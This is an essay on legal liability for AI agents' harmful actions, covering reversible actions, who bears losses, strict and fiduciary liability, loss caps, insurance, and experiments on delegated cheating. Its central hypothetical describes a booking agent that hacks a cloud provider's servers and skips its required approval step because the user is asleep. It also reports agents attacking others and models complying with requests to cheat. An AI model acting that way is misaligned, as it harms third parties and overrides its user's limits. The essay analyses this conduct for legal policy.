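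Nora still has to find out about a mistake before it is too late to reverse it. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl suggest designing agents to explain their actions to help users understand when and how to reverse them. For example, an agent could put "free cancellation until Thursday" at the top of its message about the hotel.

When Nora doesn't reply, the agent can also take an action that she can undo later. If her house insurance is about to expire, the agent can renew a policy that she is free to cancel next week. This is much safer than letting the insurance lapse while waiting for her answer.

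These measures work best for shopping and routine correspondence. They are much less useful to the executive who sends an avatar to a meeting, because the avatar has to answer people at once and can't take back a secret it has revealed. They don't help much with Bill's vote on the library either. Once the chair calls the vote, a proxy can't wait an hour for Bill to phone back, and he may not be able to change the result the next day.

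## Who should bear the losses that remain?

An agent can do serious damage even when its user is careful. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from company Y. The agent reads her name, phone number and card details from a document that a cloud company, Z, stores for her. She has set a payment limit, and with each new task she tells the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

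One day Alice asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document, and it breaks into Z's servers to get it. The break-in keeps Z offline longer and exposes other customers' documents, and identity thieves then steal from some of those customers. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the break-in a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

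The case is hypothetical, although The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes it as if real people had lost money. The case is hard because Alice had set a limit and told the agent when to ask, and Z's security met industry standards.

### Who could pay?

Four tests help decide who should pay: who controlled the risk, who could have foreseen it, who can spread the loss over many people, and who would behave differently if they had to pay. The table applies these tests to everyone involved except insurers, who can spread a loss but had no part in causing it.

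| Who | Controlled the risk? | Could foresee it? | Can spread the loss? | Would paying change their behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Only through her instructions | No | No | She might stop using the agent |
| Y, the provider | Yes, through testing and approval steps | Probably | Yes, through its prices | Yes |
| The developer of the model Y uses | Yes, through training | Probably | Yes | Yes |
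| The maker of the agent's browser tool | Barely, since the tool worked properly | Unlikely | Partly | It might block some harmful websites |
| Z, the cloud company | Partly, through its security | Perhaps | Yes | A little |
| Z's other customers | No | No | No | No |

Alice could hardly have controlled the agent better. If its written reasoning is accurate, clearer instructions wouldn't have helped, because it had identified what she wanted and went ahead anyway. IMDA cautions, though, that such reasoning may not show how a model reached its decision. She could have stayed up to watch the agent, but then she could have booked the class herself just as easily.

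Foreseeability is harder to judge. The legal test is usually whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. In IMDA's example, a company with a trading agent can foresee financial losses even if it never imagined the agent stealing from other users' accounts. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* similarly argues that, under American law, developers shouldn't escape liability for personal injury just because the path to the harm was new or obscure. Still, in May 2026 IMDA's working group thought Y could argue that nobody expects a booking assistant to attack a server. Alice could still argue this, but a developer would find it much harder after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

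Y can spread the loss much more widely than Alice can. Suppose such a break-in costs $1 million and happens once a year for every million users. Y could cover it by charging each user an extra $1 a year. If Alice had to pay, she would go bankrupt, and Z's customers would still get very little.

Comparing the agent with a human proxy gives the same answer. If Alice had asked a friend to book the class and he had broken into Z's servers, she normally wouldn't have been liable, just as Nora normally isn't liable if Tom hits a cyclist. Making Alice pay for the software's break-in would expose her to a risk she wouldn't face with a human proxy. It seems best for Y to pay the victims first and then recover a share from the model's developer if the model was at fault. IMDA's group considered an arrangement like this but warned that deciding which company should pay first would be complicated.

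### Should the provider pay only if it was careless?

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out that liability under existing law sometimes depends on what the person who caused the harm intended, and AI agents don't have intentions as people do. Someone might therefore escape liability by letting software do the harmful act. Ayres and Balkin propose using objective standards, which depend on how people behaved and not on what anyone intended.

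Alice and Y can be held to different standards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers, as experts, probably have to meet a different standard from everyday users. IMDA's group suggested judging Alice by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, and she would pass easily.

In Y's case, some scholars would ask whether the foreseeable harm outweighed the benefit of taking the risk. Suppose Y's agents cause $500,000 of damage a year, and a $100,000 testing programme would prevent half of it. Skipping the tests would be careless, because it would save Y $100,000 but cause $250,000 of avoidable harm.

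But the agent might still break in even if Y ran every reasonable test. Nobody would then have been careless, and Z and its customers would bear the loss. Even if Y had been careless, Z and its customers might not be able to prove it, because Y holds the records. Courts could deal with the problem of proof by requiring Y to show that it took care, as Cheong and colleagues suggest for cases where the defendant controls the evidence.

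Leaving the loss with the victims is harder to justify when everyone was careful. Courts could raise an objective standard of care until it covers most such cases. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), English law sometimes stretches the duty of care so far that liability becomes virtually inevitable. But if Y is going to be held liable anyway, making it pay without an argument about fault would be simpler and cheaper.

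### Should the provider pay regardless?

Some scholars would hold a provider liable for its agent's actions, as an employer is liable for an employee's. Cheong and colleagues mention Anat Lior's work and O'Keefe and colleagues' work on law-following AI.

Cheong and colleagues think the doctrine is a poor fit for AI agents. Courts decide what falls within the scope of employment partly by looking at human failings and private motives. Being drunk on duty, for example, can fall within the scope of a sailor's employment but not a truck driver's. Software doesn't get drunk or act on private motives, so these tests would rarely place its actions outside the scope.

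This may be less of a problem than it seems. An employer can escape liability for an employee's private vendetta because the vendetta has little to do with the business. Y's agent broke into Z's servers only to book the class, so Y has no similar excuse. Cheong and colleagues themselves accept the idea behind the doctrine, that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. They suggest strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, for defined categories of harm. Breaking into other people's computers would be a good first category, because an ordinary user's agent almost never has a legitimate reason to do it.

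A company that has to pay whether or not it was careful still has an incentive to test its agent, because a careful company should have fewer accidents to pay for. If testing reduces Y's break-ins from four a year to one, and each costs $1 million, Y saves $3 million a year. The Business Times objects that a company has no incentive to test if it has to pay either way, and some members of IMDA's group had the same worry. This objection is stronger if Y is a small company that would go bankrupt after a single break-in, since it would lose no more from four than from one.

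*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* raises a different difficulty. The law imposes strict liability on people who create a danger they can control, and to control a danger they must be able to recognise it. If nobody can predict what an agent will do, Y may not control it in this sense. But Y decides whether to release the agent and which tools to give it, and that seems to be enough control to justify making Y pay for a break-in.

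### Would a duty of loyalty help?

A provider with a fiduciary duty would owe its user the same loyalty that Tom owes Nora. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the law imposes such duties when one person has power over another's affairs and a contract can't specify everything the person with that power should do. Users of AI agents are in this position. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that breaching a fiduciary duty has legal consequences, so users would have a claim that a provider's ordinary terms may not give them.

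A fiduciary duty would address the $25 overpayment for the record player better than the midnight break-in. The agent broke into Z's servers for Alice's benefit, so more loyalty to her would have made the break-in more likely. Y would owe the duty to Alice, so Z and its customers couldn't base a claim on it.

A fiduciary duty could still protect principals like Alice. If Y also owed her the duties of care and obedience that Tom owes, and she had to pay Z, she could recover the money from Y because its agent hadn't asked her first. But the victims need a separate rule.

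### A cap on what users can lose

Legislators could limit what users lose through AI agents, much like the $50 limit for unauthorised use of a credit card. Suppose Nora signs a mandate allowing her agent to spend at most $10,000 on a car, and the agent agrees to buy one from Ruth for $12,000. The sale would still be valid. Nora would pay $10,050, and the agent's provider would pay the other $1,950.

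This is slightly too generous, because if the car is worth $11,000, Nora has gained $950 from the mistake. It would be fairer to let the provider choose between paying the difference and taking the car and refunding everything except $50. Either way, the provider would have a good reason to make sure its agent can't overspend.

A cap could also encourage false claims. If Nora regrets buying the car, she might say the agent ignored her instructions. A signed mandate would settle that dispute if it stated an exact limit. It would not settle the dispute if Amira complained that her agent had bought pink boxes. So a cap should apply only when an agent breaks a limit that somebody can check, and users would still bear losses from their agents' poor choices in matters of taste.

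IMDA's paper considers another kind of cap, which would limit what companies owe. The limit could be a fixed sum or depend on how many "hops" separate the victim from the agent. If liability stopped after one hop, Y might have to pay Z but not the customers whose documents leaked from Z's servers. This would make Y's risk easier to predict, but it would leave the loss with the people who had the least control over it.

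### Who insures the provider?

If Y has only $200,000, the victims won't recover $1 million from it under any liability rule. Many countries require drivers to have insurance for this reason. A law could also require providers to insure any agent that can affect people other than its user. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* proposes a compensation fund as another option. A fund that providers paid into could compensate Z's customers while Y and the model's developer argued about who was at fault.

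Voluntary insurance leaves gaps. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses that insurers can add to businesses' general liability policies from January 2026 to exclude harm arising from generative AI. A small business like Amira's should therefore check whether its ordinary policy still covers what its agent does. Armilla, a specialist company, began selling cover for malfunctioning AI tools through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Alice's home insurance might cover her for injuring a visitor, but probably not for a data leak caused by her agent.

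The biggest difficulty with insurance, compulsory or not, is that many agents can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year. It can expect one claim a year, so it must charge each business about $100. But if the businesses all use the same model, one flaw could cause 1,000 claims in a week. The insurer would owe $1 billion after collecting $1 million in premiums.

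Insurers could limit what they pay for any one flaw, and governments could cover part of the rest, as some already do for terrorism. Insurance makes a company less worried about accidents, but an insurer can counter this by charging more for an agent that fails the insurer's tests, or by refusing to cover it.

### Would people cheat if they were protected?

The strongest reason not to shield principals is that some would use the protection to cheat. Alice didn't want anyone to break into Z's servers, but another user might be pleased that her agent did something she would have been ashamed to ask for.

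Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people behave when a machine can cheat for them. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six when they had rolled a two earned them four extra cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The first study had 597 participants, and a second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate. Both gave almost the same results:

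| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people profit from a lie without stating it. Most people instruct AI agents in ordinary language, though, and the difference was smaller there. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a machine and a human, they classed about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating. There was no clear evidence that they asked the machine to cheat more. In a similar experiment about tax, with the tax going to the Red Cross, people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85%.

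In the die-roll experiment, the language models complied with requests to cheat much more often than the human agents did. Three of the four models carried out 98% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and the fourth carried out 79%. About half the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

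Other research is mixed on whether delegation makes people more selfish. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), people delegated 42% of their decisions to AI when others couldn't see the delegation, and 38% when they could. One possible reason is that delegating helps people avoid blame for selfish decisions. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people behave better in a game about avoiding a shared loss. It also cites an experiment in which people tended to choose human agents who would donate the least, so the temptation to delegate selfish choices doesn't depend on using a machine.

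Nobody in the die-roll experiments risked a fine, so the results don't show how much liability deters cheating. But if people can already avoid feeling dishonest by giving an agent a vague goal, removing liability would take away another reason to behave well. This is a good argument against protecting every principal from liability, though it does little to justify making Alice pay.

### Can the law protect only honest principals?

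A law could protect a user from an agent's unauthorised acts only if she met four conditions:

1. She set reasonable limits, or kept the ones that the provider had set.
2. Her instructions didn't invite the harm.
3. She hadn't ignored earlier signs that the agent was misbehaving.
4. She reported the problem promptly and gave up anything she had gained from it.

Alice meets the first three, and she could meet the fourth by giving up her place in the class. Someone who turned a dial to "maximize profit" and got false figures would fail the second.

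The second condition is the hardest to apply. If Nora tells the agent selling her house to "get the best price, whatever it takes", it's unclear whether she is inviting it to lie. Since a court can't know what she was thinking, it can ask whether a reasonable person would expect that instruction to lead to a lie. "Get the best price" alone probably wouldn't count as an invitation to lie, but adding "whatever it takes" might, especially if the agent had lied for her before.

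The fourth condition makes the protection less attractive to cheats, who would have to return the profit if caught. Köbis and colleagues observe that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. If the agent's records include Nora's instructions, they could show whether she was honest.

These conditions could be unfair to people who don't know how to set limits, so providers should start every user with safe defaults, such as a low spending cap and a rule against sending messages without approval. These would protect beginners automatically, and experienced users could remove them if they accepted more of the risk. Providers should also avoid controls like the dial, because Köbis and colleagues warn against designs that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do.

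### What money can't repair

If a hijacked agent insults one of Amira's customers, her provider could pay for the lost sale, but the customer may still think she is rude. Similarly, compensating Z's customers can't make strangers forget what they read in the leaked documents.

Disclosing in advance that an agent is acting for you can reduce the damage if something goes wrong. If Amira's emails say that an AI agent wrote them and that she hasn't read them, an insult is less likely to look like her opinion. We don't know how much this would help. According to *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), researchers know little about how AI affects people's decisions to punish someone. Disclosure also doesn't excuse every mistake. If Amira lets the agent keep insulting customers, the notice only shows that she knew she wasn't checking its emails.

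A correction works best when it is quick and reaches everyone who saw the mistake. If the agent sent the insult to one customer, Amira can phone him. If it posted the insult publicly, she can post a correction in the same place, but some people will see only the insult. The provider may hold the best evidence, so the law could require it to give her the relevant records and, if they support it, a written statement that someone hijacked the agent or that the agent ignored an instruction. This might help Amira more than a small payment would.

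She can also disavow the act, saying she neither wanted nor authorised it. People have more reason to believe her if she can show the limits she set, stops the agent at once and gives up anything she gained. She can't convincingly disavow an agent's false promise while keeping the order it won her. The owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh would have struggled to disavow its post after leaving the agent running for six days. Disavowals also become less convincing with each mistake.

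If she supervised the agent badly, she still deserves blame for that. She should admit it, apologise herself and change how she uses the agent.
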